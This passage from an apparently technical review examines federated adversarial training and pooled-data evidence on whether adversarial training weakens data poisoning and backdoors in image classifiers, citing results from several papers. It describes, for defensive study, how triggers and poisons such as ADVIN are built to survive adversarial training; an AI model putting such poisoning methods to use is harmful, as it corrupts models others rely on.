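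Training was unstable and failed to converge when the ratio of adversarial samples was fixed at 0.5 or 1.0. Training worked when clients used a ratio of 0.1, or one perturbed image per batch, for the first 200 rounds and then a higher ratio for the remaining 2,300. Zizzo and colleagues tried ratios from 0.5 to 0.9 for the second stage and found that 0.8 gave the highest robust accuracy.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
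|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no adversarial training | 0.0% | 82.61% |
| Fixed ratio of 0.5 or 1.0 | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| 0.1 for 200 rounds, then 0.5 | 27.68% | 74.81% |
| 0.1 for 200 rounds, then 0.8 | 33.69% | 72.28% |
| Pooled data, starting at 0.1 | 37.21% | 82.11% |

Using a ratio of 0.8 instead of 0.5 in the second stage raised robust accuracy by six points and lowered clean accuracy by two and a half points. If every search uses all 40 steps, a batch at 0.8 needs 33 times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with 21 times at 0.5. Over the whole schedule, the higher ratio increases total computation by just over half.

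Waiting until round 400 to switch from the low ratio to a higher one slowed convergence significantly. Clients need the low ratio long enough to stabilise training, but every extra round at that ratio delays learning from perturbed samples.

Zizzo and colleagues saw the same instability with fixed ratios of 0.5 and 1.0 on pooled data, so it does not come from federated learning alone. Starting at 0.1 also helped there. Federation does seem to have lowered clean accuracy. The pooled model was ten points more accurate than the best federated one on clean images, but only three and a half points more accurate on perturbed ones. The pooled run used a different optimiser, which may explain part of the gap.

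*RobQFL*, the study of federated quantum models, provides some further support for a gentle start. It compared models trained on clean data for 50 rounds and then adversarially for 30 with models trained adversarially from the beginning. The models with a clean start generally kept higher clean accuracy, and they improved steadily as more clients trained adversarially, while the others were erratic. But the models with a clean start trained for 80 rounds and the others for only 20, so the extra training could account for much of the difference.

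A client cannot easily run such a schedule on its own. If the server selects three clients at random per round, each of the 3,500 FE-MNIST users takes part about twice on average over the 2,500 rounds. At most 600 users can take part in the low-ratio stage. The server therefore has to tell each client which ratio to use.

It is also unclear how well 0.8 would work in another federation. Finding it required several full training runs and test data from the users, and Zizzo and colleagues acknowledge that such a search is not feasible in every federated system. A different ratio might also have been best under their more thorough PGD attack, which lowered robust accuracy on FE-MNIST further.

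### Samples, loss weights and clients

Papers on federated adversarial training use similar words for three quantities: the share of samples in a batch that a client perturbs, $K/N$; the weight $\lambda$ that a client puts on the adversarial part of its loss; and the share of clients that train adversarially. A figure such as "50% adversarial training" could refer to any of these.

The sample share and the loss weight are closely related. FedBAT, for example, weights the adversarial loss by $\lambda$ and the clean loss by $1-\lambda$. Perturbing a randomly chosen share $K/N=\lambda$ of a client's samples gives the same gradient on average as this weighted loss. FedBAT's weight of 0.875 on CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds to perturbing 56 images in a batch of 64.

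The weighted loss takes more computation, however, because the client perturbs every sample and also processes every clean original. With 64 images and ten PGD steps, it takes 768 pairs of forward and backward passes, while a half-perturbed batch takes 384. The weighted loss gives a less noisy gradient because it includes both versions of each image. Reducing $\lambda$ saves no computation unless $\lambda$ reaches zero, so a client with a slow processor has to reduce $K$ instead.

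The share of clients works at the level of the whole system. Suppose 40 clients hold 1,000 images each, and 15 of them train adversarially at a ratio of 0.8 while the rest use only clean images. The 15 clients perturb 12,000 of the 40,000 images. The system-wide share is

$$\frac{15}{40}\times 0.8 = 0.375\times 0.8 = 0.30$$

A paper could describe this system as having 37.5%, 80% or 30% adversarial training. When clients hold different amounts of data, the system-wide share is the average of their ratios, weighted by each client's number of samples. If the same 15 clients held 60% of the images, the system-wide share would be 48%.

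A system-wide share of 0.30 can come from all 40 clients perturbing 30% of their images, or from fewer clients each perturbing a larger share. The two arrangements give the same average update in expectation only if all clients have similar data and take a single gradient step before the server averages their updates. With more local steps, the clean clients' models and the adversarially trained ones diverge before averaging. Robust aggregation can make the difference larger, as Kim, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* when they concentrated the perturbed samples on 15 of 40 clients.

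Random selection of clients also makes the share of adversarial samples vary between rounds. If the server picks three of the 40 clients in each round, about 23% of rounds will include none of the 15 that train adversarially. The other rounds will have shares of about 0.27, 0.53 or 0.80, even though the long-run average is 0.30. *Robust Smart Home Face Recognition under Starving Federated Data* (2022) avoids rounds with no adversarial training by selecting the participants first and then choosing which of them will train adversarially. It separately sets the ratio within those clients' batches, which it calls the "Adversarial Training Batch Ratio".

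*RobQFL* also treats the two settings separately. Clients that used adversarial training perturbed half of every batch, and the share of such clients varied from zero to 100%. The task was small, with 15 simulated clients classifying three kinds of digit in 8-by-8-pixel images. The table shows average accuracy across perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.5 for models that started from clean training.

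| Clients training adversarially | System-wide share of perturbed samples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 13.6% |
| 20% | 0.10 | 15.0% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 14.9% |
| 75% | 0.375 | 15.4% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 16.3% |

The first three clients supplied half of the gain. The averages are low because all the models failed almost completely at budgets of 0.2 or more. These results are for evenly mixed data, and the benefit disappeared on label-sorted data.

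The share of clients that train adversarially also affects how much the perturbation budget matters. When no more than half of the clients did so, the training budget made almost no difference to robustness, because the clean clients dominated the average. When all of them did, training on budgets of 0.3 to 0.5 gave 43% accuracy at a test budget of 0.1, compared with 36% for training at 0.1. The best ratio may therefore differ between budgets.

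### When clients have limited computing power

Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, let the share of adversarial samples differ between clients. Their method, pFedDef, combines adversarial training with personalised federated learning, which gives each client its own model. The server sets a target share $G$, and each client $c$ has the resources to perturb at most a share $R_c$ of its data. The client's actual share, $F_c$, must not exceed $R_c$.

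At first, every client perturbs the target share or as much as its cap allows, whichever is smaller. The algorithm then picks clients with spare capacity, one at a time, and raises their shares in small steps to make up the shortfall. pFedDef treats each client's data as a mixture of a few underlying types, and the algorithm tries to bring the perturbed share of each type close to $G$. Otherwise the well-equipped clients might make up the total but leave some types with too few perturbed samples.

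Kim and colleagues tested this with caps of 0.7 for some clients and zero for the others. Suppose 40 clients have equal amounts of similar data, half of them have each cap, and the target is 0.5. Without compensation, the system-wide share is 0.25. If the capable clients all go up to 0.7, it reaches 0.35, still short of the target. At least 29 clients would need the higher cap to reach 0.5. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, robustness rose with the number of capable clients, and compensation helped most when there were few of them. Clean accuracy stayed about the same.

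A lower target may be enough. As Kim and colleagues raised $G$ for pFedDef, robustness increased and clean accuracy slowly fell, but both changed very little above 0.3. The gains from additional PGD steps also levelled off after five. A client that perturbs 30% of its samples with five steps needs about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary training, compared with six times if it perturbs half of them with ten steps. Kim and colleagues varied the two settings separately, so combining the reductions might perform worse than either alone.

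Clients can save more computation by reusing perturbed samples. In pFedDef, they create a new set only once every $Q$ rounds. Reusing a set for ten rounds reduces the computation needed to make perturbations by 90% compared with making new ones every round. As $Q$ increased, robustness first improved and then declined. Kim and colleagues attribute the initial improvement to the training data changing too fast for the model when $Q$ is very small.

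The levelling-off at 0.3 seems to conflict with the FE-MNIST results, where 0.8 was clearly better than 0.5. Both the datasets and the attacks differ. Kim and colleagues studied internal evasion attacks, in which one client uses its own model to build inputs that fool another client's. Under pFedDef the two clients' models differ, so some of these attacks fail anyway. Zizzo and colleagues trained a single shared model and attacked it directly.

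Kim and colleagues also found that robustness depends heavily on the attacker. With a single shared model and a ratio of 0.5, standard FAT correctly classified 77% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images when an outsider built them on a separate model, but only 30% when the attacker was a participating client, which has a copy of the shared model. A ratio that looks adequate against outsiders may therefore give much less protection against other clients.

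### Ratios in use, and the missing test against poisoning

The table lists ratios from these and more recent papers, with the attacks used to evaluate them.

| Source | Share of samples or loss weight | Clients training adversarially | Evasion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues, 2020 | Samples: 0.5; on FE-MNIST, 0.1 then 0.8 | All participants | PGD on the shared model |
| Hong and colleagues, 2021 | Loss weight: 0.5 | 20% to 100% | PGD and AutoAttack |
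| Kim and colleagues, 2022 | Samples: target of 0.5, with caps of 0 or 0.7 in one test | All, or only those with capacity | PGD by other clients and outsiders |
| Kim and colleagues, 2023 | Samples: 0.5; 0.4 in one comparison | All; 15 of 40 in one comparison | PGD on the shared model |
| Qiao and colleagues, 2024 | Loss weight: 0.875 on CIFAR-10 | All | Several, including PGD and AutoAttack |
| *RobQFL*, 2025 | Samples: 0.5 | 0% to 100% | PGD |
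| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | Samples: 1.0 | All | Four, including single-step and PGD |
| Xiong and colleagues, 2026 | Equal mix of clean and perturbed images | All | Transfer attacks from another client's model |

Half is still the most common share of adversarial samples, although the FE-MNIST experiments showed in 2020 that it can fail from the start. Zizzo and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues in 2022, compared several shares by accuracy under evasion. Not every share was chosen through such a search. The *RobQFL* experiments varied the number of clients but kept the sample share fixed.

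None of these studies tuned the ratio against poisoning during training. Zizzo and colleagues tested FAT with malicious clients, but only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, in the set-up where clients perturbed half of each batch. They cited the amount of computation as the reason for using only two datasets, so they never tested their FE-MNIST schedule with malicious clients. Kim and colleagues tested label flipping in 2022, also without varying the ratio. Chen and colleagues came closest to a search when they tested different ratios against malicious deletion requests, which act after training.

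A share of adversarial samples that works well against evasion could be too high or too low against poisoning. A larger share might make it harder for a poisoned pattern to influence the model, but it might also make honest updates differ more from one another, so a malicious update could more easily pass as normal. Finding out which effect is larger would require testing different shares during a poisoning attack.

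Malicious clients also lower the system-wide share of adversarial samples, because they can ignore the instruction to perturb their data. Zizzo and colleagues tested Krum and the trimmed mean with up to 24 malicious clients out of 51. If the 27 honest clients perturb half of their samples and the malicious clients perturb none, the system-wide share is only 0.26. To bring it back to 0.5, the honest clients would have to perturb 94% of their samples, but the server cannot calculate this percentage without knowing how many clients are malicious.

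## When adversarial training weakens poisons: evidence from training on pooled data

Choosing a share of adversarial samples to resist poisoning makes sense only if adversarial training weakens poisons. Most evidence on this comes from pooled data, where one trainer holds the whole dataset and an attacker has tampered with some or all of it. In these experiments, adversarial training stops some poisons almost completely and has little effect on others. It can also make a backdoor easier to plant. The outcome depends largely on how closely the training perturbations resemble the poison.

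### The argument in a linear model

A model that has learned to ignore small changes to its input cannot rely on a trigger that is itself a small change. Take the earlier linear classifier with a trigger feature, but let the trigger raise that feature from 0 to $s$, and let the attacker give the triggered training samples the label +1. A weight $w > 0$ on this feature raises the score of a triggered input by $sw$. During adversarial training, the perturbation can shift the feature by up to $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, so the weight changes the worst-case margins by

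$$(s-\varepsilon)\,w \ \text{ on poisoned samples} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\varepsilon\,w \ \text{ on all others.}$$

If $s$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the weight helps no sample, so training pushes it towards zero even if the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data.

A visible patch is much larger than the usual perturbation budget. If the trigger moves the feature by 1 and training uses a budget of 8/255, the trigger adds $w$ to the score, where $w$ is the feature's weight, and the worst perturbation subtracts only about $0.03w$. Ordinary samples also lose $0.03w$, and there are far more of them, so the result depends on how strongly each sample influences the weights. With the logistic loss, a sample with margin $m$ has an influence proportional to $1/(1+e^m)$. Suppose that, before the model has learned the trigger, ordinary samples have a margin of 3 and the mislabelled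 poisoned samples a margin of −3. Each poisoned sample then has 20 times the influence of an ordinary one. Even if only 1% of the samples carry the trigger, they push $w$ up about six times as strongly as the ordinary samples push it down, so the backdoor survives.

A neural network can avoid even the small harm to ordinary samples, for example by using a unit that responds only when the trigger feature exceeds 0.5. A shift of 0.03 does not switch this unit on for an ordinary input or off for a triggered one. Perturbations can defeat every such detector only if the budget is at least half the trigger's size, because an ordinary and a triggered input can then reach the same midpoint.

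Adversarial training may also make a model more likely to learn a visible trigger. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. An ordinary model may classify these images easily, with a margin of 4, so the trigger adds little. If adversarial perturbations cut the margin to 1, each sample's influence rises fifteenfold, and learning the trigger is an easy way to recover the lost margin.

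These calculations assume that the trainer perturbs the poisoned samples along with the rest, but a malicious client can leave its own samples unperturbed. With a trigger of size 0.02 and a budget of 0.03, adversarial training on pooled data would suppress the trigger weight, whereas in a federation the malicious client's samples would still gain $0.02w$ from that weight. Results on pooled data may therefore overstate the protection in federated learning.

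### Patches, faint patterns and two kinds of perturbation

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied both the trigger and the perturbations used in training. For one trigger, they added a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard patch to 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images without changing any labels. For another, they blended a cartoon image faintly into 5% of the training images and relabelled those images as the target class.

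They compared the usual perturbations, which change pixel values, with spatial ones, which move pixels to slightly different positions. The budget for a spatial perturbation limits how far the transformation's parameters can be from the values that leave the image unchanged, so it is not comparable with a pixel-value budget such as 8/255.

| Trigger | Perturbation in training | Budget | ASR | Clean accuracy |
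|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | None | – | 100% | 94.8% |
| Patch | Pixel values | 12/255 | 100% | about 80% |
| Patch | Pixel values | 16/255 | close to 0% | about 70% |
| Patch | Spatial | 0.025 | 3.0% | 84.2% |
| Blended image | None | – | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Blended image | Pixel values | 4/255 | 4.6% | 87.2% |

Changing pixel values worked well against the blended image but badly against the patch. Spatial perturbations worked well against the patch but left the blended image with a success rate of about 80%. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving the pixels distorts a small patch, so the model has no consistent pattern to learn. Both kinds of perturbation worked against a third kind of trigger, which warps the whole image smoothly.

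The results for the blended image broadly fit the linear argument. Blending at a strength of 0.1 changes each pixel by a tenth of the difference between the two images, so by at most about 25/255 and often much less. A budget of 4/255 was enough, although it was less than half of that maximum.

The patch may have failed at 16/255 because the model, which had lost about 25 points of clean accuracy, had become less able to fit rare patterns of any kind. Trigger size does not explain the failure, since a checkerboard can change pixels by far more than 16/255.

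Random perturbations take far less computation but protected far less, so much of the protection came from searching for the worst perturbation. Random spatial changes that reduced clean accuracy to about 84% left the patch with a success rate of 45%, compared with 3% for adversarial changes at a similar accuracy. Random noise left the blended image with a success rate of 57% at 87% accuracy.

Gao, Wu and colleagues extended the tests in a 2023 journal version of the paper, which has the same title. Spatial training with budgets of 0.025 or 0.05 greatly weakened clean-label patches over a range of poison rates. When the attacker also changed the labels, a budget of 0.075 was necessary, and it still failed once 10% of the training data carried the patch. Training with pixel-value perturbations of 8/255 almost removed the blended-image backdoor at blending strengths up to 0.15 and greatly reduced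 it at 0.2. Training that limited the overall size of the perturbation (the L2 norm) to 128/255, instead of limiting the change to each pixel, also worked against the blended image.

### Combining perturbations

A defender rarely knows the trigger in advance, so Gao and colleagues combined pixel-value perturbations of 2/255 with spatial perturbations of 0.025 in a method they call composite adversarial training. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks, all of which relabelled the poisoned images except one clean-label attack. The method lowered the average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, and no attack exceeded 6%.

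Average clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it fell from 75.9% to 56.2%, and one blended trigger still succeeded 22.9% of the time.

Another defence in the comparison, neural attention distillation, repairs the model after training, using a fine-tuned copy of the same model as its teacher. It kept 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an average attack success rate of 7.8%, but unlike the hybrid, it requires some data the defender knows to be clean.

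Which kinds of perturbation were used mattered more than how many. Gao and colleagues also combined pixel-value perturbations with "perceptual" ones, which limit the change in a network's internal features. This stopped the blended and warping triggers but not the patches, because neither kind of perturbation breaks up a patch.

They also designed an attack for an adversary who knows about the defence. It makes small changes to 1% of the training images so that an adversarially trained model will respond to the trigger. The attack succeeded less than 3% of the time against training at 8/255. However, it succeeded only 48.7% of the time against a model with no defence, so it was fairly weak. Gao and colleagues suspect that the optimisation problem was too hard to solve well. The only defence they tested against this attack was pixel-value training, so it is unclear how the hybrid would fare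 against an informed attacker.

### When robustness to evasion makes backdoors easier

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) reported that adversarial training made backdoor attacks more successful. They placed a small sticker in the corner of some images from the target class and left the labels correct. They then trained one model normally and one adversarially on each dataset they used.

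| Dataset | Budget | Robust accuracy, ordinary → adversarial training | Backdoor success, ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0% → 93.4% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 0.1% → 18.4% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

Adversarially trained models were still more vulnerable than ordinary ones when the attack was less conspicuous. On CIFAR-10, a single-pixel trigger succeeded 31.1% of the time against the ordinary model and 69.8% against the adversarially trained one. The success rates were 15.2% and 88.9% when the poison rate was a fifth of the original, and 31.4% and 95.1% when the sticker was moved to a random corner of each image.

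Weng and colleagues attribute the increase to the features that the two models use. Ordinary models rely partly on faint patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can erase. Adversarial training discourages the model from using these patterns, so it depends more on features that survive perturbation. A sticker survives, and the attacker has made it an almost perfect predictor of the target class.

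Weng and colleagues point out that this explanation is incomplete, because adversarial training also helped a trigger made of fragile pixel-level features. The trigger removed the blue channel from a small region, and adversarial training raised its success on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. The paper's NeurIPS 2020 meta-reviewer favoured a narrower claim than a general trade-off, namely that robust models use different features and so tend to pick up triggers that consistently accompany one class.

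The same tendency can help a defender after training. Some defences reconstruct the likely trigger from a finished model and retrain the model to ignore it. Weng and colleagues tried one such defence on CIFAR-10 models with a complex watermark as the trigger. It cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary model and from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. The ordinary model had learned from relabelled images and the other from correctly labelled ones, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

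### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The two groups agree where their experiments overlap most. Weng and colleagues used pixel-value perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with a small clean-label patch. Gao and colleagues also found that backdoor success rose with the budget in such conditions, up to 12/255. The groups disagree about how far this finding generalises, and Gao and colleagues argue that Weng and colleagues overlooked the effect of larger budgets.

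A large budget is not enough by itself, though. On MNIST, backdoor success rose even at a budget of 0.3, nearly five times 16/255. Whether a backdoor disappears may depend on how much the budget impairs learning in general. MNIST is an easy dataset, and the model kept 98.8% clean accuracy at that budget, while the CIFAR-10 model had fallen to about 70% when its backdoor disappeared. A budget of 0.3 is also less than half the largest possible change to a pixel, so the midpoint argument does not predict that a strong sticker would fail.

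The poison rate probably explains little. Weng and colleagues state that they poisoned 5% of the training examples, all from the target class. But one ImageNet class contains only about 0.1% of the images, so the 5% is more likely a share of the target class. On CIFAR-10, that would be 0.5% of the dataset, the rate Gao and colleagues used for their patch. The increase also persisted when Weng and colleagues lowered the rate.

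Most of the difference comes from the type of trigger and the kind of perturbation. Weng and colleagues did not report results for spatial adversarial training, which worked best against patches. Their watermark results fit this explanation less well. A watermark resembles a blended image, which training on pixel-value perturbations should weaken, but on CIFAR-10 adversarial training raised the watermark attack's success rate from 84.2% to 90.9%. This might be because the watermark was strong or localised enough to behave more like a patch. Without a test that varies the watermark's strength, knowing that a trigger covers the whole image is not enough to predict whether the defence will work.

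### Training on simulated poisons

Adversarial training can also use poisons in place of evasion examples. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, developed this approach mainly for targeted poisoning, in which an attacker alters training images so that the model misclassifies one particular test image. The attacker never needs to touch the test image itself. For a target $x_t$ and a false label $y_t$, the attacker looks for poisoned images $x_p$ that solve

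$$\min_{x_p}\; L\big(\theta(x_p),\, x_t,\, y_t\big)$$

where $\theta(x_p)$ stands for the parameters the model ends up with after training on data that includes the poisons. The defender does not know the real target, so it makes up new ones throughout training. For each batch, the method has four steps:

1. Divide the samples at random into a poison group and a target group.
2. Give the targets a false label, normally the most common label in the poison group.
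3. Run a few steps of a poisoning attack, altering the poison group so that training on it would push the targets towards the false label.
4. Train on both groups with their correct labels.

For the third step, Geiping and colleagues mostly used gradient matching. This attack alters the poisoned images so that training on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would. The defender can use the model's actual parameters at that point in training, which a real attacker has to guess, so five steps are enough to create the poisons where the original attack used 250.

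The defence worked against several attacks on CIFAR-10. With three-quarters of each batch in the poison group, the success rate of gradient matching fell from 90% to 0% for models trained from scratch. The success rate of another attack, MetaPoison, fell from 69.5% to 10%. Training against gradient matching also protected models from attacks that the defender had not simulated. Plots of the models' internal features suggest that the defence worked because the model treated poisoned images near the target as mislabelled members of the target's own class, so they no longer moved the target into another class. But training from scratch with the defence took about 16 times as long as ordinary training.

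#### Comparison with ordinary adversarial training

One experiment compared the method with ordinary adversarial training. The trainer retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network, on data in which 1% of the images were poisoned. Each success rate comes from 20 trials with different targets.

| Training | Poison success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 92.0% |
| Evasion examples, budget 8/255 | 5% | 77.8% |
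| Evasion examples, budget 16/255 | 5% | 59.0% |
| Simulated poisons, 25% of batch | 90% | 91.2% |
| Simulated poisons, 50% of batch | 70% | 89.8% |
| Simulated poisons, 75% of batch | 10% | 88.6% |

Ordinary adversarial training had the lower attack success rate, 5% compared with 10%, but in 20 trials that is a difference of only one attack. The 11-point difference in clean accuracy is more meaningful. Both methods took about 40 minutes, compared with eight for undefended training. The experiment also suggests that the usual half of each batch can be too little against poisoning, at least for simulated poisons. Two methods that search the training data for suspicious samples did better in this setting, with no successful attacks and more than 91% clean accuracy.

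#### Attackers who know the defence

Geiping and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the training procedure and, where the trainer started from a pretrained model, its exact parameters. In the best response they found, the attacker trained its own model with the same defence and created poisons for that model. They used such adaptive attacks wherever possible in their main experiments, so the low success rates above already allow for an informed attacker. Also running the defence while optimising the poisons weakened the attack, because it obscured the gradients the attacker needed. The attack's success rate rose only slowly as the share of poisoned data increased to 10%.

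#### Patches are harder to simulate

The method was less effective against visible patches. Geiping and colleagues added a 4-by-4-pixel patch, either a noisy checkerboard or a small logo, to 5% of the training data. Optimising a worst-case patch during training took six hours and barely reduced the attack's success rate. Pasting in a patch from another image in the batch added no training time and worked better, lowering the success rate from 69.9% to 25.8% for the checkerboard and from 79.7% to 25.6% for the logo. Clean accuracy stayed above 91%.

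Patching images in this way is a standard technique called CutMix, and it takes little computation. In the journal version of their paper, Gao and colleagues found that CutMix weakened clean-label patches but gave far from satisfactory protection when the attacker had also changed the labels.

### Poisons spread over the whole training set

Adversarial training does well against another kind of poison, which adds a faint pattern to every training image so that the model learns the pattern instead of the content. The labels stay correct, but the model does badly on clean test images because they lack the pattern. People who publish data sometimes want this effect, to stop others from training on it. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) generated patterns in which each pixel is a fixed combination of its neighbours. Ordinary training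 on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images reached only 11.8% test accuracy.

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) introduces ADVIN, a poison designed to survive adversarial training. Earlier poisons of this kind used fragile features, which adversarial training teaches a model to ignore. The attacker instead trains its own model adversarially and uses it to add robust features of another class to each image, choosing the same wrong class for every image of a given class. The victim learns, for example, to associate cat features with the label "dog", and then fails on real cats and dogs.

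The effect of both poisons depends on the training budget relative to the size of the poison. The table shows accuracy on clean test images, with the accuracy of a model trained on unpoisoned data in brackets.

| Training budget as a share of poison size | Neighbour patterns | ADVIN |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 33.2% (87.1%) | 22.2% (90.2%) |
| One quarter | 57.1% (84.8%) | 56.5% (85.1%) |
| One half | 81.3% (81.2%) | 67.4% (67.9%) |

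In both cases, a training budget of half the poison's size restored clean accuracy almost completely. This matches the midpoint argument, although that argument does not strictly apply when every training image is poisoned. The two experiments measured size with different norms, so their similar figures at one quarter are probably a coincidence.

ADVIN's most striking result depends on a large mismatch between the attacker's budget and the defender's. When Wang and colleagues allowed the attacker changes of up to 32/255 but used a training budget of only 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 51.7% to 0.6%. With a training budget of 16/255, it fell only from 52.5% to 44.3%.

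The attacker also has to control nearly all the data. With 80% of the images poisoned, the model reached 80.6% clean and 37.9% robust accuracy. With 20% poisoned, both figures were within half a percentage point of those from training on unpoisoned data. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saw a similar recovery even without adversarial training, reaching 87.6% clean accuracy when 40% of the images were unpoisoned. A few dishonest clients would therefore struggle to do much damage with this kind of poison.

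#### Making fragile features look robust

An attacker can damage robust accuracy without a larger perturbation budget than the defender's. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, proved this for a linear classifier with one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature averages 1 in the direction of the correct label, each weak feature averages 0.1, and test-time perturbations can shift any feature by 0.2. A perturbation can then move a weak feature's average to −0.1, so it points to the wrong label. Adversarial training on clean data teaches the classifier to ignore the weak features.

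Now the attacker adds 0.2 to every feature of the training data in the direction of the correct label. A weak feature then averages 0.3 in training, and still averages 0.1 after the worst perturbation. It looks robust, so the classifier uses it. At test time the feature averages only 0.1 before any perturbation, and an evasion attack can reverse its sign. With 300 weak features and a standard deviation of one third in each feature, robust accuracy falls from about 99% to at most 0.1%.

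Tao and colleagues showed that a training budget of 0.3 would solve the problem in this example, since it reduces the poisoned weak features to zero. They also proved that, for any data, a training budget of $2\varepsilon$ is enough to resist test-time perturbations of $\varepsilon$ when the attacker has changed the training data by at most $\varepsilon$. This is because every test-time perturbation of an original image lies within $2\varepsilon$ of the poisoned version of that image, so training has already covered it.

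On CIFAR-10, with attacker and defender both limited to perturbations of 8/255, the poison lowered robust accuracy against 20-step PGD from 50.6% to 37.6%. Clean accuracy rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, so anyone who checked only that would have thought the model had improved. Raising the defender's limit to 14/255 brought robust accuracy up to 52.9% and clean accuracy down to 80.0%.

Here too, the attacker had altered the whole training set. When 80% of the data was left clean, robust accuracy was 50.6%, the same as with no attack.

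### The cost in accuracy

Most of the successful defences above lowered clean accuracy. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, argues that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. The analysis uses kernel ridge regression, a method that makes predictions from an input's similarity to the training samples and that serves as a simplified model of very wide neural networks. If the attacker adds $m$ nearly identical poisoned samples with the label $y_t$, the model's output on a triggered input changes by

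$$\Delta f = k_0\, y_t\, \frac{m}{n\lambda + k_\zeta m}$$

Here $k_0$ is the similarity between the triggered input and the poisoned samples, $k_\zeta$ is the similarity of a poisoned sample to itself, $n$ is the number of training samples and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method favours simple models. The effect grows in proportion to $m$ at first and then levels off, so an attacker gains most from the first few poisoned samples.

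The defence adds a penalty for sensitivity to the input:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big] + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big\|^2$$

Granziol's penalty is closely related to adversarial training. For a small L2 budget $\varepsilon$, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|$, so adversarial training penalises the norm of the input gradient. Granziol penalises the squared norm, which is easier to analyse, and proves that a larger $\kappa$ reduces the effect of the poison but also the model's capacity to fit its training data, including the honest data.

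The result is weaker than a proof about ordinary adversarial training. The approximation holds only for small perturbations, and a poorer fit to the training data does not always mean lower test accuracy. For a linear model, the penalty has the same effect as a larger $\lambda$ and does not specifically target the trigger.

In Granziol's experiments with deep networks, however, a larger penalty reduced test accuracy. The table gives results for an attack that added a small L-shaped trigger to 2% of the training images and relabelled them.

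| Penalty $\kappa$ | 90 passes over the data: accuracy / ASR | 450 passes: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% / 82.1% | 84.2% / 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% / 72.0% | 82.3% / 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% / 6.6% | 79.1% / 70.7% |

The backdoor remained strong until the penalty was large, then almost disappeared, much as the patch did between 12/255 and 16/255 in Gao and colleagues' tests. Training longer at the largest penalty recovered four points of accuracy but also restored most of the backdoor. A low attack success rate (ASR) can therefore mean that the model has not finished learning. Granziol sees some evidence that longer training improves the trade-off between accuracy and ASR, but the gain is small. At an ASR of about 82%, the longer run was 1.4 points more accurate.

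### Conditions that decide the outcome

The table lists the conditions under which adversarial training on pooled data helped or failed. "Pixel-value" and "spatial" refer to the perturbations used in training.

| Condition | The poison became much weaker | The poison survived or became stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger type | Faint blended image with pixel-value training; small patch with spatial training (Gao and colleagues) | Small patch with pixel-value training up to 12/255; blended image with spatial training (Gao and colleagues) |
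| Budget relative to trigger or poison size | Half the poison's size restored clean accuracy (Sandoval-Segura and colleagues; Wang and colleagues) | One quarter or less left large losses in clean accuracy, and 8/255 did not stop stickers (Wang and colleagues; Weng and colleagues) |
| Poison rate | Most rates below 10% for relabelled patches with spatial training (Gao and colleagues) | 10% for relabelled patches with spatial training; even low rates for stickers with pixel-value training (Gao and colleagues; Weng and colleagues) |
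| Label changes | Correct labels: a spatial budget of 0.025 to 0.05 was enough. Changed labels: it took 0.075 (Gao and colleagues) | Correct labels with pixel-value training: backdoor success rose (Weng and colleagues) |
| Attacker's knowledge | Attackers who copied the defence still mostly failed against training on simulated poisons (Geiping and colleagues) | Attackers who controlled all the data and designed poisons for adversarial training sharply reduced robust accuracy (Wang and colleagues; Tao and colleagues) |

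## Tests in federated systems with poisoning clients

In adversarial training on pooled data, the trainer perturbs every sample, including the poisoned ones. In a federation, poisoning clients need not run the defence, honest clients never see the poisoned data, and the server averages both kinds of update. Honest clients therefore cannot remove the poison and can only counteract its effect on the shared model through their own updates. In the most detailed of the tests below, this approach cut the backdoor success rate from 85–100% to 2–23%. But the honest clients in that test trained on reconstructions of the attacker's trigger, and the system also refused to classify uncertain inputs. There is much less evidence that the generic perturbations of ordinary federated adversarial training (FAT) produce a similar reduction.

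### What honest clients can do about a backdoor

In the earlier example of a linear classifier with a trigger feature, the trigger raises the feature from 0 to $s$, and the attacker wants the classifier to label triggered images of class −1 as +1. The feature is always 0 in an honest client's data, so ordinary training gives that client no gradient for the feature's weight, $w$. Only the poisoning clients change this weight, and they increase it.

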